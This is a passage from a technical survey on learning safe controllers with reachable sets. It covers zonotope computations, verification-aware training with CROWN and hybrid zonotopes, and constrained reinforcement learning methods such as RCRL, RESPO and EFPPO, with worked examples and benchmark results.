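The methods described so far learn a value function and derive the safe set and the controller from it. A designer who has a model of the system can instead compute reachable sets geometrically and use them to define the loss for training the controller, without learning a critic. Some methods compute the sets once, before training. Others recompute them throughout training, because the sets change whenever the controller does.

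### Zonotopes and sound approximations

Set computation needs shapes that a program can store and transform cheaply. A common choice is the zonotope, which consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g called generators:

Z = { c + b₁·g₁ + … + b_m·g_m, with every coefficient b between −1 and 1 }

In the plane, one generator gives a line segment, two give a parallelogram, and more give polygons symmetric about the centre. The program applies a linear map by multiplying the centre and each generator by the map's matrix, and it adds a disturbance by appending generators to the list.

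Suppose the braking car is 14.5 to 15.5 m from the wall and moving at 9.8 to 10.2 m/s. Its zonotope has centre (15, 10) and generators (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.2). A 0.1-second step of full braking moves the centre to (14.025, 9.5) and turns the second generator into (−0.02, 0.2), because a faster car ends up closer to the wall. If a gust can shift the car by 1 cm, the program adds (0.01, 0) as a third generator.

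This calculation is exact because the step is linear. For nonlinear dynamics, the program uses a linear approximation and allows for the largest possible error, which makes the computed set either larger than the true one (an over-approximation) or smaller (an under-approximation). The purpose of the set determines which of these is sound.

| Set | Sound approximation | Reason | Cost of a loose approximation |
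| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward reachable set of one controller | Over-approximation | If it misses every obstacle, so does the true set | Safe controllers may fail the check |
| Safe set or reach-avoid set | Under-approximation | Some control really does succeed from every state in it | Usable starting states are lost |
| Backward reachable tube | Over-approximation | Every state outside it really is safe | Usable starting states are lost |

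Simulated trajectories under-approximate the forward set, so they can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out.

### Training on sets computed in advance

Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, train a controller to follow a planned route to a goal despite disturbances. Their "backward reachable sets" contain states that can reach the goal safely, so they are reach-avoid sets. A standard planner first produces a nominal trajectory, which is a list of states and inputs that would reach the goal if there were no disturbance. The program then builds one zonotope around each planned state, working backward from the goal:

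1. It starts with a box around the last planned state, inside the goal.
2. It shrinks this set by the largest disturbance and the largest linearization error, so that a step aimed at the smaller set always ends in the original one.
3. It enlarges the result by the corrections that the input can make, and maps it back one step through the inverse of the linearized dynamics.
4. It keeps a zonotope that fits inside the result and inside an obstacle-free box around the previous planned state. It then repeats the process from step 2.

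The bound on the linearization error grows with the square of the box size, so doubling the width of a box quadruples the bound. A larger box can therefore lead to a smaller safe set, which is why the program optimizes the box sizes.

The resulting theorem guarantees that, from every state in one set, at least one allowed input takes the system into the next set, whatever the disturbance. A sequence of such inputs leads to the goal. The theorem does not identify these inputs, so the network has to learn them.

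At step k, let x̃ be the planned state and ũ the planned input. The network outputs

u = ũ + R · tanh( W · [ (x − x̃) ∘ h(x − x̃) ] )

Here h is an ordinary ReLU network, ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and W and R are trainable. When the system is exactly at the planned state, the bracket is zero and the controller applies the planned input. The tanh function keeps the correction between −R and R, and a final clipping step enforces the actuator limits. Each time step has its own weights.

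For the loss, the program samples a state in the current set, simulates one step without disturbance, and measures how far the next state is from the next planned state x̃′. It measures this distance in units of the next set's generators, after shrinking that set by the disturbance. If G is the matrix of those generators and G⁺ its pseudoinverse, then

d = G⁺ · ( f(x, u) − x̃′ )

Let |d| be the size of the largest entry of d. If |d| is at most 1, the next state lies in the shrunken set, and the disturbance cannot push it out of the full set. The loss for each sample is

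|d| + 0.1 · exp( max{ |d| − 1, 0 } )

A small additional penalty keeps R from growing. The exponential term is constant inside the set and makes the loss only 10% steeper just outside it, so training mainly pulls states toward the centre of the next set and does little to enforce its boundary.

States near the boundary are the hardest to bring back, so at each time step the program takes 60 samples from there and 40 from the whole set. It trains on 70 of these and uses the other 30 to decide when to stop. These 100 samples are enough partly because each time step is a separate problem. The next set already accounts for all later steps, as the next state's value does in a Bellman equation. Unlike a learned value, the sets are fixed before training, so the training target does not change.

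Xu and colleagues tested the method on a Dubins car, a simple vehicle model with a position and a heading, among three rectangular obstacles. Training took seven to nine minutes per route on a laptop processor. All 1,000 simulated runs on each of three routes avoided the obstacles and reached the goal. The researchers used a method called conformal prediction to turn this result into a statistical guarantee. The result is more impressive because the test disturbances were up to three times the declared bound. However, one of the three printed starting points lies inside an obstacle on the printed map, and another lies outside the operating area.

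The researchers also compared the network with a controller that solves an optimization problem at each step to find an input leading into the next set. That controller fails if no such input exists, and the network still reached the goal from one starting state where it failed. The network also succeeded in every run when the researchers enlarged one route's starting set by 10%, 20% and 30%. Since the sets are under-approximations, a controller can succeed from some states outside them, but the theorem does not cover those states. The paper does not compare the network with a controller trained by RL.

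### Recomputing forward sets during training

A program that trains on forward sets has to recompute them after each change to the controller's weights. It also has to differentiate them to find how each weight affects their size and position.

The hard part is passing a set through a neural network. A widely used algorithm called CROWN encloses the network's output between two linear functions of its input. For example, if a ReLU unit's input x lies between −1 and 2, its output lies between (2/3)·x and (2/3)·x + 2/3, a gap of 2/3. If the input were between 1 and 4, the unit would leave it unchanged and there would be no gap. Training can therefore tighten the bounds by moving the units' input ranges away from zero, even if the controller's behaviour hardly changes.

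A second source of looseness is ignoring how quantities depend on each other. Suppose a car's initial speed v is between 9.8 and 10.2 m/s, and its controller brakes at 5 + 2·(v − 10) m/s² for half a second. Faster cars brake harder, so every car slows to exactly 7.5 m/s. A program that stores speed and braking as two separate intervals computes a range of 7.1 to 7.9 m/s.

DiffReach, a tool that Shen and Chou (2026) present in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, reduces this loss of information. It represents each set as a linear or nearly linear function of the starting state plus an interval for the error. At each control step, CROWN bounds the controller's output in the same form, and the program then carries the set through the dynamics. The training loss for a controller is

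loss = tracking error + λ · average of log(1 + S)

Here S is the sum of the forward set's widths over all state variables and time steps. The tracking error compares the network's actions and the resulting states with recordings of an existing controller. Early in training, the computed sets can be so large that the loss becomes unstable. The program therefore starts with a horizon of one step and gradually lengthens it, while reducing the starting uncertainty from a large value to the intended one.

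This loss rewards predictability but doesn't ensure safety, because a narrow tube can still intersect an obstacle. DiffReach therefore leaves obstacle avoidance to a planner that penalizes plans whose forward sets touch an obstacle. On a drone and on a task of pushing a T-shaped object, training with this loss gave much tighter sets and only slightly worse tracking or prediction.

Shen and Chou do not report training times, but the set computation is fast. For six coupled drones with 72 state variables in total, computing the sets for 100 steps took 0.2 seconds on a single graphics card. In the position variables, the sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as the range spanned by 100,000 simulated trajectories. In a smaller benchmark, splitting the starting set into eight parts reduced the computed volume from 92 to 28 and raised the computation time from 2 to 5 milliseconds.

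Computing tight reachable sets over long horizons remains difficult. For a drone with a neural controller, the median volume of the computed sets was 1.9 times the sampled volume at the standard horizon and 18.6 times at five times that horizon. These medians exclude trajectories whose computed sets became infinite, which happened in 42% of cases. Splitting reduced the longer-horizon ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite cases to 24%.

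In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) train a controller using only a loss on its reachable sets, without a reward or an existing controller to imitate. The loss pulls the centre of each forward set toward the goal and penalizes overlap with obstacles and the volume of the sets. They compute the sets with CROWN in every training iteration. On a unicycle, a three-variable vehicle model, the trained network reached the goal in 24 steps, and none of the computed sets touched an obstacle. A linear controller also avoided the obstacles in simulation, but its computed sets were too loose to prove that it would always do so.

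In another unicycle test, the researchers trained one controller with a high weight on volume and one with a low weight. The two controllers behaved almost identically, but the high weight gave much tighter bounds. Part of the benefit of such training is therefore that a fast verifier can confirm the controller's safety more easily.

Another term in the loss encourages the set to stop moving near the goal. In one test, the set at step 23 lay entirely inside the set at step 22. A vehicle in the step-22 set is therefore still in it one step later, and so at every step after that. This set was about 5.5 units long and the goal only 1, so the result proves the vehicle stays near the goal but not that it stays inside it.

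An earlier method estimated the gradient numerically by making small changes to the controller and recomputing the sets. Chaudhury and colleagues found that it took 188 seconds to train a controller for a simple oscillator, while their own method took 45 seconds. The numerical method also performed poorly on the unicycle.

### Exact sets for small networks

A zonotope is convex, but a ReLU network can bend a convex set into a non-convex one. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (Chung and Kousik, 2025) avoids approximating the network by using hybrid zonotopes. These add two-valued coefficients (−1 or 1) and linear constraints that link the coefficients. Each combination of the two-valued coefficients selects one flat piece of the set. A ReLU unit needs only one such coefficient because it either passes its input through or outputs zero. The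 description of the set therefore grows linearly with the number of units, while the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

The program finds the smallest scale factor r for the input set at which the network's outputs still touch the unsafe region, and training minimizes the loss 1 − r. If r = 0.6, the outputs still touch the unsafe region when the input set is at 60% of its size, so the network is unsafe. If r = 1.3, the input set would have to grow by 30% before the outputs touched the unsafe region. The loss therefore also measures how much room is left when the outputs and the unsafe region are separate, whereas their overlap volume is always zero in that case.

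To find r exactly, the program has to solve an optimization problem in which some variables can take only two values. The solution often stays the same when the weights change slightly, so its gradient is useless for training. Chung and Kousik therefore let these variables take intermediate values when they compute the gradient. They run the exact check every five iterations and stop training when it succeeds.

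In one benchmark, the new method moved a network's outputs out of an unsafe square in 0.1 seconds for 30 units, 11 seconds for 120 and 48 seconds for 240. An earlier exact method needed 27 minutes for 20 units and timed out at 30. Each iteration of the new method still took ten times as long with 240 units as with 120, and almost all of that time went into computing the gradient.

The method can also prove safety with no time limit. In one example, the controller set the acceleration of a moving point. The researchers chose a non-convex safe region and trained the controller until every state in the region stayed in it after one step, which guarantees that the system never leaves the region if it starts there. Training took 12.6 seconds for a network with three hidden units. But the designer has to supply a region that a controller can keep the system inside, and training failed with a high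 learning rate or a simpler optimizer.

They also compared forward and backward sets on a drifting car that had to park between obstacles. Training on forward sets took 13.7 seconds and produced a network that chooses a manoeuvre in under a millisecond. NeuralPARC, their earlier method, computed a backward set in 9.5 seconds and needed about 0.6 seconds more to find a manoeuvre for each piece of the set. The backward set shows where the car can start safely, whereas forward training can fail if the designer chooses a starting set with no safe solution. But the computation required for forward training does not depend on the number of time steps.

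### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

Reachable sets can also correct an RL policy's actions instead of training the policy. Kochdumper and colleagues proposed this method, called action projection, in 2022. The policy suggests an action, and a program replaces it with a nearby action that zonotope computations show to be safe. The program must run at every control step, and the policy may be unsafe without it.

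Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, instead train a policy that a verifier can confirm is safe for its first K steps from every state in a chosen starting region. Their loss combines the task reward, a penalty for failures in simulation, and a penalty computed from CROWN's bounds on the forward sets. The dynamics must be a known neural network or close to one. The policy learns from the task reward as in ordinary RL, but computing the CROWN penalty requires the dynamics model.

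Training directly for 50 steps is hard because the bounds are initially very loose. The program therefore starts with a short horizon and lengthens it as training succeeds. Training the policy to be safe at step 20 may make it unsafe at step 10, so the program keeps a list of starting regions that failed or nearly failed at any step and continues to train on them.

Differentiating through a long chain of steps also takes a lot of memory. Wu and colleagues divide the horizon into phases and start each phase from the bounds computed at the end of the previous one. Only the last phase contributes to the gradient. For a 20-step horizon in the lane-following task, 20 training epochs on one starting region took 25 seconds with this technique and 186 seconds without it.

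One policy may not be enough for the whole starting region. After the main training, the program finds the parts of the region where it cannot verify the policy, groups them by the kind of failure, and trains a copy of the policy for each group. It repeats this until it has a verified policy for every starting state. At run time, the starting state determines which policy to use. On the hardest task, controlling a drone in three dimensions, a single policy covered 75% of the starting region and several policies together covered all of it.

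| Task | State variables | Steps verified from every start | Same, best baseline | Share of starts the best baseline verifies for the longer horizon | Average reward | Reward, best baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 99.8% | 214 | 383 |
| Driving among moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 82.6% | 401 | 393 |
| 2D drone, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 60.4% | 401 | 411 |
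| 2D drone, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 57.1% | 364 | 374 |
| 3D drone, fixed obstacles | 12 | 15 | 4 | 41.1% | 122 | 145 |

The baselines are RL methods that discourage failure but do not train for verifiability, and the best one differs from column to column. In lane following, the best baseline could already be verified for 80 steps from 99.8% of the starting region, so the tenfold gain is less dramatic than it looks. Covering the remaining 0.2% also came with a 44% lower reward. The gains on the drone tasks are much broader.

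The verified horizons are short in real time. For the 2D drone, 50 steps of 0.02 seconds each last one second. Wu and colleagues also sampled ten million starting states and found no failures over whole episodes of 500 steps. On the 3D drone, the best baseline was safe from only 88.3% of sampled starting states.

### Differentiating a distance or sampling a reward

Reinforcement learning could train a controller using the sets of Xu and colleagues without differentiating the dynamics. The controller would receive a reward of 1 whenever the next state lands in the next set, and 0 otherwise, and would learn from samples which actions bring more reward.

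A controller that keeps every state in the sets against every disturbance earns the full reward. It also minimises the distance loss if that loss counts only the distance outside the set. The reward and this loss therefore favour the same controllers, provided the network can achieve this and training covers all those states and disturbances. The loss of Xu and colleagues also favours controllers that aim for the centre.

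The reward and the loss can rank controllers differently when no controller succeeds everywhere. Suppose controller A brings nine of ten sampled states to |d| = 0.9 and the tenth to 3, while controller B brings all ten to 1.05. A earns the higher reward because it keeps nine states inside and B keeps none. But the loss of Xu and colleagues, without the penalty on R, is lower for B (1.16) than for A (1.27).

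The distance loss has a less noisy gradient than the RL reward. Suppose the next state equals the action u, the set runs from −1 to 1, and the controller outputs u = 1. The distance |u| has a slope of 1, so a single evaluation shows that u should decrease. The reward is flat on both sides of the boundary, so its slope doesn't show which way to move u, and RL instead adds random noise to the action and checks which direction earns more reward. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the usual estimator multiplies each reward by the noise and divides by 0.04. The estimates average −2.0, which correctly indicates that u should decrease, but their standard deviation is 2.9. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the average takes about 210 samples, or about 57 if the program first subtracts the average reward.

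If the controller instead outputs u = 2, only about one sample in 3.5 million lands in the set, so RL learns almost nothing, even though the distance still has a slope of 1. Using the negative distance as the reward solves this problem, but the estimate remains noisy. With several controls and many steps, the noise in all the other actions also affects the total reward. Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by differentiating a learned critic, but the critic's errors then enter the gradient.

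Unlike the distance loss, CROWN's bounds cover a whole set of starting states at once, without sampling. The bounds are loose, though, which can push training toward controllers that are easier to bound but no safer.

Computing the exact gradient requires a model of how each action changes the next state. If the model is wrong, for example because it assumes a dry road when the road is icy, the gradient has the same error every time, and more samples do not correct it. RL can learn from the real system or from a simulator that it cannot differentiate. This matters most when objects make contact. If a robot's hand just misses a box, a small change in its motion still doesn't move the box, so the gradient is zero. Random actions will sometimes hit the box, so RL can learn their effect. Shen and Chou list contact-rich motion among the problems that DiffReach does not yet handle well.

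## How is a task reward combined with a reachability constraint?

A policy trained only to maximize the safety value doesn't learn to perform the task. A drone trained this way would hover in the emptiest part of the room. One solution is to train a separate task controller and override it at run time when the system is about to leave the safe set. Another is to include the safety requirement in training, so that a single policy learns to earn reward while staying in the safe set.

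### A bound on expected cost

The standard model for the second approach is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It adds a cost to ordinary RL, for instance 1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere. If R(s) is the discounted reward that a policy expects from state s, and C(s) the discounted cost, the learner has to

maximize the average of R(s) over starting states, subject to the average of C(s) ≤ η

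The designer chooses the threshold η. Suppose a drone crash has a cost of 1 and ends the flight, and η is 0.05. A policy that crashes on 4% of its flights satisfies the bound. If it earns more reward than a policy that never crashes, it is the better solution to the CMDP. If one flight in 25 starts beside a pylon, a policy that hits the pylon every time also satisfies the bound, even if there is an easy way around. With discounting, a policy can crash on every flight and still satisfy the bound, because at γ = 0.99 a crash at step 300 adds only 0.049 to the discounted cost.

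Setting η to zero closes these gaps in theory. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) proves that, because costs are never negative, the expected total is zero only if the policy never fails. But a zero threshold makes training difficult. The usual algorithm maximizes R − λ·C and raises the multiplier λ as long as C is above the threshold. If failure is unavoidable from some starting states, C never reaches zero and λ keeps rising until the reward hardly matters. In the paper's experiments, this approach led to few violations but earned almost no reward.

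A designer can also fix λ in advance, which turns the constraint into a penalty. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that with any large enough penalty, every optimal controller is safe and performs the task as well as any safe controller can. But a large penalty can prevent training from finding an optimal controller. So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated one-legged hopper with two penalty weights. It was safe in 68% of runs with a weight of 1 but in 4% with a weight of 10, probably because the larger penalties destabilized training.

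### A constraint at every state

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the bound on average cost with a separate constraint for each starting state. Let V^π(s) be the smallest margin that policy π meets from s. Their method, RCRL, has two objectives:

- From a state in the safe set, it maximizes R(s) subject to V^π(s) ≥ 0.
- From any other state, it maximizes V^π(s), which makes the worst violation as small as possible.

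A margin of exactly zero counts as safe here. The safe set is unknown in advance, so the program cannot apply these rules directly. Instead, it maximizes R(s) + λ(s)·V^π(s) at every starting state, where the multiplier λ(s) is a neural network. Training raises λ(s) where V^π(s) is negative and lowers it where V^π(s) is positive.

For example, suppose that from one state a fast manoeuvre earns a reward of 10 with a value of −0.5, and a slow one earns 6 with a value of +0.5. The slow manoeuvre scores higher once λ exceeds 4, and because it satisfies the constraint, λ then stops rising. From a second state, the rewards are the same, but the fast manoeuvre has a value of −3 and the slow one −1. The slow manoeuvre scores higher once λ exceeds 2, but its value is still negative, so λ climbs to its upper limit and the reward becomes irrelevant. The learned multiplier therefore separates safe states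 from unsafe ones. With a single multiplier for all states, the second state would make the policy too cautious in the first.

The critic learns V^π from Fisac's discounted equation. As in other actor-critic methods, it measures the safety of the current policy. The set of states this policy keeps safe equals the true safe set if the starting states cover that set and the policy satisfies every constraint.

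Yu and colleagues first tested their method on a double integrator, where the learned safe set closely matched one computed on a grid. They then had a simulated drone follow a circle of radius 1 centred at height 1 while keeping its height between 0.5 and 1.5, which put parts of the circle off limits. Over five training runs, drones trained with their method tracked the permitted part of the circle accurately without violations. A method based on a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the system may approach failure, also avoided violations, but its drone only flew back and forth horizontally. Drones trained with an expected-cost bound or a fixed penalty earned more reward by leaving the permitted heights.

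RCRL was also tested on three tasks from Safety-Gym, a standard benchmark in which simulated robots move past obstacles to a goal. The robots receive only 76 to 112 sensor readings, so the program has to estimate the margin from the nearest obstacle that the sensors detect. RCRL had the lowest violation rates, with reward similar to or higher than that of the other constrained methods. However, it often violated constraints early in training because it explores the edge of the safe set.

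### Estimating the chance of failure

Ganai and colleagues developed RESPO (Reachability Estimation for Safe Policy Optimization) partly in response to RCRL. They object that RCRL minimizes only the worst violation on a trajectory when the system is outside the safe set. For example, a drone blown out of its permitted corridor might be able to return in five steps by a route that goes up to 2 m outside, or stay 1.9 m outside forever. Staying has the smaller worst violation, so it scores better under RCRL. The worst violation also gives a weak training signal, because improvements elsewhere on the trajectory don't change it.

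RESPO minimizes the discounted sum of violations instead. At γ = 0.9, this sum is 8.2 for returning to the corridor and 19 for staying outside. At γ = 0.5, the sums are 3.88 and 3.80, so staying outside again has the lower sum. The theorem therefore guarantees a return to the safe set, when one is possible, only if γ is close enough to 1. It also assumes deterministic motion.

Ganai and colleagues illustrate the difference with a double integrator that starts in a permitted state but cannot avoid leaving the permitted region. The RESPO controller returns to the safe set, but the RCRL controller does not. However, the cost in this test is 1 anywhere outside the region, so RCRL scores all violations the same. A cost that increased with the size of the violation would have given it more guidance.

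The other objection concerns randomness. If gusts are random, nearly every state has some small chance of leading to failure, and a strict division into safe and unsafe states would leave almost nothing safe. RESPO therefore estimates φ(s), the probability that the policy ever enters the failure set from s:

φ(s) = 1 if s is in the failure set, and otherwise the expected φ(s′)

This recursion is exact because failure is a yes-or-no event. The expected smallest margin has no such recursion, because the average of a minimum generally differs from the minimum of an average. To make training converge, the program multiplies φ(s′) by a discount factor γ, which makes the learned estimate p(s) too low for distant failures. At γ = 0.99, a failure that is certain to happen 100 steps away gives p = 0.37 instead of 1.

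The policy then maximizes

(1 − p(s))·[ R(s) − λ·C(s) ] − p(s)·C(s)

This is the usual objective with a zero cost threshold where p is near 0, and it counts only the violations where p is near 1. A single multiplier is enough because the factor 1 − p stops states that cannot be made safe from increasing it.

The tests covered six benchmark tasks with up to 76 observations, using five training runs of nine million steps each. In PointButton, a robot must press a series of buttons while avoiding moving objects. RCRL earned slightly more reward than RESPO there, but had more than three times as many violations. In HalfCheetah, a simulated runner earns reward for distance in either direction but must not go too far backward. RESPO earned the most reward of the safety methods on this task and had no violations, though it did not eliminate violations on every task.

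These results are less favourable to RCRL than those in its own paper. Ganai and colleagues found that RCRL tended toward either high reward with many violations or low reward with few. However, they tested it on partly different tasks, and with random policies and sometimes random dynamics, for which it was not designed. Their ablation is more informative, because it gave RCRL their probability estimate but kept its worst-violation critic in place of their summed cost. The cost stayed very high, so both the estimate and the summed cost seem necessary.

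In a final test, two drones had to pass through a tunnel one at a time without hitting the walls or coming within 0.5 m of each other. Preferably, they would also stay within 0.8 m of each other to communicate. RESPO's drones never hit a wall and usually kept the minimum distance, but exceeded the communication range while one waited for the other. The other methods' drones hit the wall.

### A budget instead of a multiplier

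So and Fan avoid the multiplier altogether. They use the epigraph form, a standard device from optimization that moves the objective into the constraints. It adds a variable z, which is a budget for the task cost. In this report's sign convention, their value function is

W(s, z) = max over controls of min{ smallest margin, z − total task cost }

W is at least zero if some control keeps the system safe and its cost within the budget z. The smallest z for which this holds is the lowest cost at which the task can be done safely.

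Suppose a drone flies two legs and can take a short or a long route on each. On the first leg, the short route costs 1 with a margin of 2 m, while the long route costs 3 with a margin of 4 m. On the second leg, the short route costs 1 but clips a corner, with a margin of −1 m, while the long route costs 4 with a margin of 3 m. The last three columns give min{ smallest margin, z − cost } for three budgets z.

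| Routes | Total cost | Smallest margin | z = 2 | z = 5 | z = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short, short | 2 | −1 | **−1** | −1 | −1 |
| Short, long | 5 | 2 | −3 | **0** | 2 |
| Long, short | 4 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Long, long | 7 | 3 | −5 | −2 | **3** |

With a budget of 2, the best plan is the one with the lowest cost, which crashes. With a budget of 10, the best plan is the most cautious one, which gains an extra metre of margin but has a cost 2 higher than necessary. The right budget is 5, the smallest for which the best score reaches zero, and it selects the safe plan with the lowest cost.

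The program does not need to list whole plans, because W has its own Bellman equation:

W(s, z) = max over u of min{ l(s), W(s′, z − c(s)) }

Each step subtracts its cost c from the budget. In the example, a drone that starts with 5 and takes the short first route has 4 left, exactly enough for the long second route. If it takes the long first route, it has only 2 left, and no safe plan fits within that budget.

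So and Fan's algorithm, EFPPO, trains in two stages. First, a modified version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic algorithm, learns a policy and a value function that cover every combination of state and budget. Then EFPPO finds the right budget for many sampled states by repeatedly halving an interval. It trains a second network on these results to predict the budget from the state.

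They argue that a budget is easier to work with than a multiplier. A large multiplier makes training unstable because it scales the gradients. A budget is only added inside the minimum and does not change the size of the gradients. It is also in the same units as the task cost, so a designer can usually guess an upper limit for it.

In the experiments, each system had to enter a goal region and stay there without violating its constraints. The hopper has 12 state variables. A simulated F16 fighter jet has 17, and it had to settle at a low altitude inside a narrow corridor.

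| Training method | Hopper: safe | Hopper: settled at goal | F16: safe | F16: settled at goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No constraint | 0% | 89.3% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Fixed penalty, weight 1 | 67.6% | 66.1% | 65.7% | 74.2% |
| Fixed penalty, weight 10 | 3.7% | 8.7% | 0% | 9.2% |
| Multiplier, zero cost threshold | 72.4% | 8.7% | 82.7% | 1.2% |
| EFPPO | 83.3% | 84.3% | 82.3% | 84.3% |

Some random starting states may be unsafe whatever the controller does, so a 100% safety rate may be impossible. The table lists safety and success separately, but the EFPPO figures imply that at least two-thirds of runs achieved both. The multiplier method kept the jet equally safe but almost never completed the task.

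On the F16, the policy with a fixed, generous budget of 1.8 was safe in 85.6% of runs but settled at the goal in only 2.2%. With the predicted budget, the safety rate fell by three percentage points, which So and Fan attribute to small errors in the network that predicts the budget.

### Reaching a goal at minimum cost

Many tasks end when the system reaches a goal, and the designer wants it to get there using little energy. A weighted sum of energy use and an arrival bonus is a poor objective for this, because with the wrong weights the best policy is to stay put. Bounding the energy in a CMDP doesn't solve the problem either, because no policy can reach the goal if the bound is too low, and a loose bound allows the policy to waste energy.

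So, Ge and Fan (2024), in *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning*, extend the budget idea to such tasks. Their method, RC-PPO, adds two variables to the state. One is the remaining budget z. The other is a flag y that starts at −1 and changes permanently to +1 if the system enters the failure set. With r(x) positive inside the goal and C a positive constant, the new goal function is

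min{ r(x), −C·y, z }

This quantity is at least zero only if the system is at the goal, has never failed, and has stayed within its budget. The reach-avoid problem with a cost is now a pure reaching problem, and the smallest starting budget that solves it is the minimum cost. The flag makes this reduction possible, but it records only whether a failure has happened, so it can't distinguish a trajectory that barely avoids failure from one that stays far from it.

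On simulated robots, RC-PPO reached the goal about as often as earlier methods, at up to 57% lower cost. RC-PPO assumes deterministic motion. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* extends the problem to random motion with an actor-critic method called RAPCPO. This method does not enforce the reach-avoid requirement at every training step.

### Splitting a task into reachability problems

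No budget or multiplier is necessary if the task is to reach a threshold rather than accumulate reward. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) study two such tasks in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, which introduces the DOHJ-PPO algorithm. The first is to reach a goal and avoid failure both before and after arrival, and the second is to reach two goals.

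The first task has a simple solution in two stages. The program learns the ordinary safety value V, and then solves a reach-avoid problem in which the goal function r is replaced by min{ r, V }:

Q(s) = min{ l(s), max{ min{ r(s), V(s) }, max over a of Q(s′) } }

A drone that lands on a rooftop pad too fast to stop might have r = 1 and V = −2. The new goal function gives it −2, so the landing does not count. For two goals A and B, the score for arriving at A is the smaller of the current score at A and the best score the system can still achieve at B, and vice versa.

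*Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (2026) proves that both splits remain exact when a disturbance opposes the controller, and applies them to drug dosing. Its controller pursues the goal until r is at least as large as V, then switches to pure avoidance because a higher goal score can no longer raise the smaller of the two numbers. The paper warns that this rule may work badly when the value functions are inaccurate, as they often are in RL.

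*Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control* (Sharpless, So and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to longer instructions in temporal logic. It breaks the value of the whole task into a graph of simpler values. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) shows that even with a perfect value function, a policy that always picks an action with the highest value may postpone the task forever. For example, if a robot can reach its goal now or later, moving and waiting may both score 1, so the robot may wait at every step. Sharpless and colleagues solve this with a policy that also takes past states into account.

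### Learning safety and performance from one equation

The budget also leads to a self-supervised method. In continuous time, z falls at the rate c, so it behaves like one more state variable. W then satisfies

min{ l − W, W_t + max over u of [ ∇ₓW · f − c·W_z ] } = 0, with W(x, z, T) = min{ l(x), z }

W_z is the rate at which W rises with the budget. The equation above is the HJ equation for avoiding failure until time T and ending with some budget left. Hirsch and colleagues call this kind of problem a constrained terminal-set task, and their uniqueness theorem covers it. So and Fan credit the continuous-time version to Altarovici, Bokanowski and Zidani, who used it in 2013 to solve a two-dimensional problem numerically.

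A network can train on this residual as DeepReach does, with one extra input. *A Physics-Informed Machine Learning Framework for Safe and Optimal Control of Autonomous Systems* (Tayal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combines safety and performance in this way. When the budget is very large, the cost no longer matters and W equals the safety value V. One network therefore represents both the safe set and the lowest safe cost from each state.

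However, if the cost depends on the control, for example as u², the best control is no longer always at one of its limits. For the u² cost, with dynamics linear in u and positive W_z, the best control is b/(2·W_z), clipped to the limits, where b is the slope of the control's effect on W.

| Approach | What sets the trade-off | Aim where failure is unavoidable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CMDP | Cost threshold chosen by the designer | None specific to those states |
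| RCRL | A learned multiplier for each state | Smallest worst violation |
| RESPO | Estimated failure probability and one multiplier | Smallest discounted sum of violations |
| Epigraph form, by RL or the HJ equation | Smallest budget that permits a safe plan | Smallest worst violation, if the budget is large |
| Reach a goal and always avoid failure | The lower of the goal score and the margin | Highest possible value of that lower score |

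### What the convergence proofs require

RCRL and RESPO both have proofs that training converges to a locally optimal policy. Neither requires the designer to know the safe set, but both require the networks to learn at very different speeds. In RCRL, the critics must learn fastest, then the policy, then the multiplier. RESPO adds a failure estimate that must learn more slowly than the policy but faster than the multiplier. If the estimate learns too fast, it describes the current policy instead of the safest one. If it learns too slowly, the multiplier can grow very large before the estimate is ready. Ganai and colleagues tried both, and the policy became too cautious each time.

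The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, and that the ratio of each learning rate to the next faster one shrinks to zero. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments only approximate these conditions. In their drone test, the ratio of the policy's learning rate to the critic's grew from one fifth to one instead of shrinking, although the program updated the policy only at every fourth step.

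The multiplier causes another difficulty. RCRL's practical objective matches the intended one only as the multiplier's upper limit goes to infinity. Ganai and colleagues derive a finite limit that is large enough for RESPO:

λ > R_max / [ (1 − γ)·γ^T·H·P ]

R_max is the largest reward per step, T the length of an episode, H the smallest difference between two costs, and P the smallest probability of reaching a sampled state. With R_max = 1, γ = 0.99, T = 1,000, H = 1 and P = 0.01, the guarantee requires λ to exceed 230 million. No network would train well with such a large weight, so any λ that is practical for training is too small for the guarantee.

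*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* proves a stronger result for values stored in a table. Its method converges to the best task value that any safe policy can achieve, not just a local optimum. This requires a problem-dependent gap to be positive and a constant K in the combined objective to be large enough. As the gap shrinks to zero, the required K grows without limit.

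The epigraph form makes it easier to separate the mathematics from the training. The original problem and the budget problem are exactly equivalent, and the equivalence requires only an upper limit on the cost, not knowledge of the safe set. So and Fan do not claim that EFPPO converges, and say that useful convergence statements are difficult for practical deep RL. RC-PPO, however, has a proof of convergence to a local optimum, given by So, Ge and Fan. With any of these methods, an error in a trained value network can still make an unsafe plan appear to be within budget or an unsafe state appear safe.

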